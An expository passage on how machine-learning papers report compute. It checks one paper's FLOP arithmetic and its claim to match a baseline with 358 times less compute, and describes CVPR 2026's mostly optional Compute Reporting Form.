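To judge any of these comparisons, a reader needs to know what computing resources each method used, and recent papers report different parts of this. Pan and Yao give training time and peak memory for every method but do not name the GPU. Teymourian and colleagues report using an RTX 4090 for their timing comparison. They timed only the training loop, repeated each run, and checked that other processes and overheating had not slowed the GPU. Neither paper reports the total computing resources used for tuning.

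Habibi and colleagues report that training their model took 3.99 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which they calculate is 358 times less than Bartoldson and colleagues' 1.43 × 10²¹. They give no GPU type or training time. The paper states the length of pretraining as 700 epochs in one place and 400 elsewhere, a difference that would change the total considerably.

The 400-epoch figure for pretraining is probably right, and so is the arithmetic behind the factor of 358. Training the same network without pretraining took 1.19 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Assume this was 400 epochs of ordinary training, which takes as much compute as three forward passes per image. Pretraining takes as much as seven, because it performs full updates on two altered copies of each image and runs a third copy forward only. Adding 400 epochs of pretraining gives a total of 3.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, very close to the reported total, while adding 700 epochs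 would give about 6.0 × 10¹⁸.

The comparison is weaker than the arithmetic. Habibi and colleagues say that the two models faced different versions of AutoAttack and are not directly comparable. Their model's accuracy was 70.59% under the attack transferred from a ResNet-50, below the 73.71% of the model it supposedly matches with a fraction of the compute. The FLOP count covers only one training run, but the headline accuracy is an average over five, and the sweeps used to find the settings took many more.

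Conferences have begun to ask for this information. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, introduced a Compute Reporting Form for its 2026 edition. Every submission has to include the form, but authors have to complete only two of its five sections, which cover the hardware and a verification of the submission and take about five minutes. The optional sections ask for:

- the compute needed to train and evaluate the final model and the strongest baseline
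- the total compute used in development, including failed attempts
- anonymised training logs.

CVPR (2026) asks authors to cover their primary experiments in the form and to report the final model if they trained several times. Authors who cannot or prefer not to give figures can instead give a reason, such as commercial secrecy or missing records.

The optional questions are the right ones, because the answers would show whether a new method and its baseline had similar budgets, and how much searching came before the published run. CVPR encourages answers with awards for efficiency and transparency. But it keeps the forms from reviewers, publishes only anonymised and aggregated results, and deletes the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. The data may show how much compute the field uses as a whole, but reviewers will still have only the paper to help them judge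 whether a two-point gain came from a better method or a longer search.
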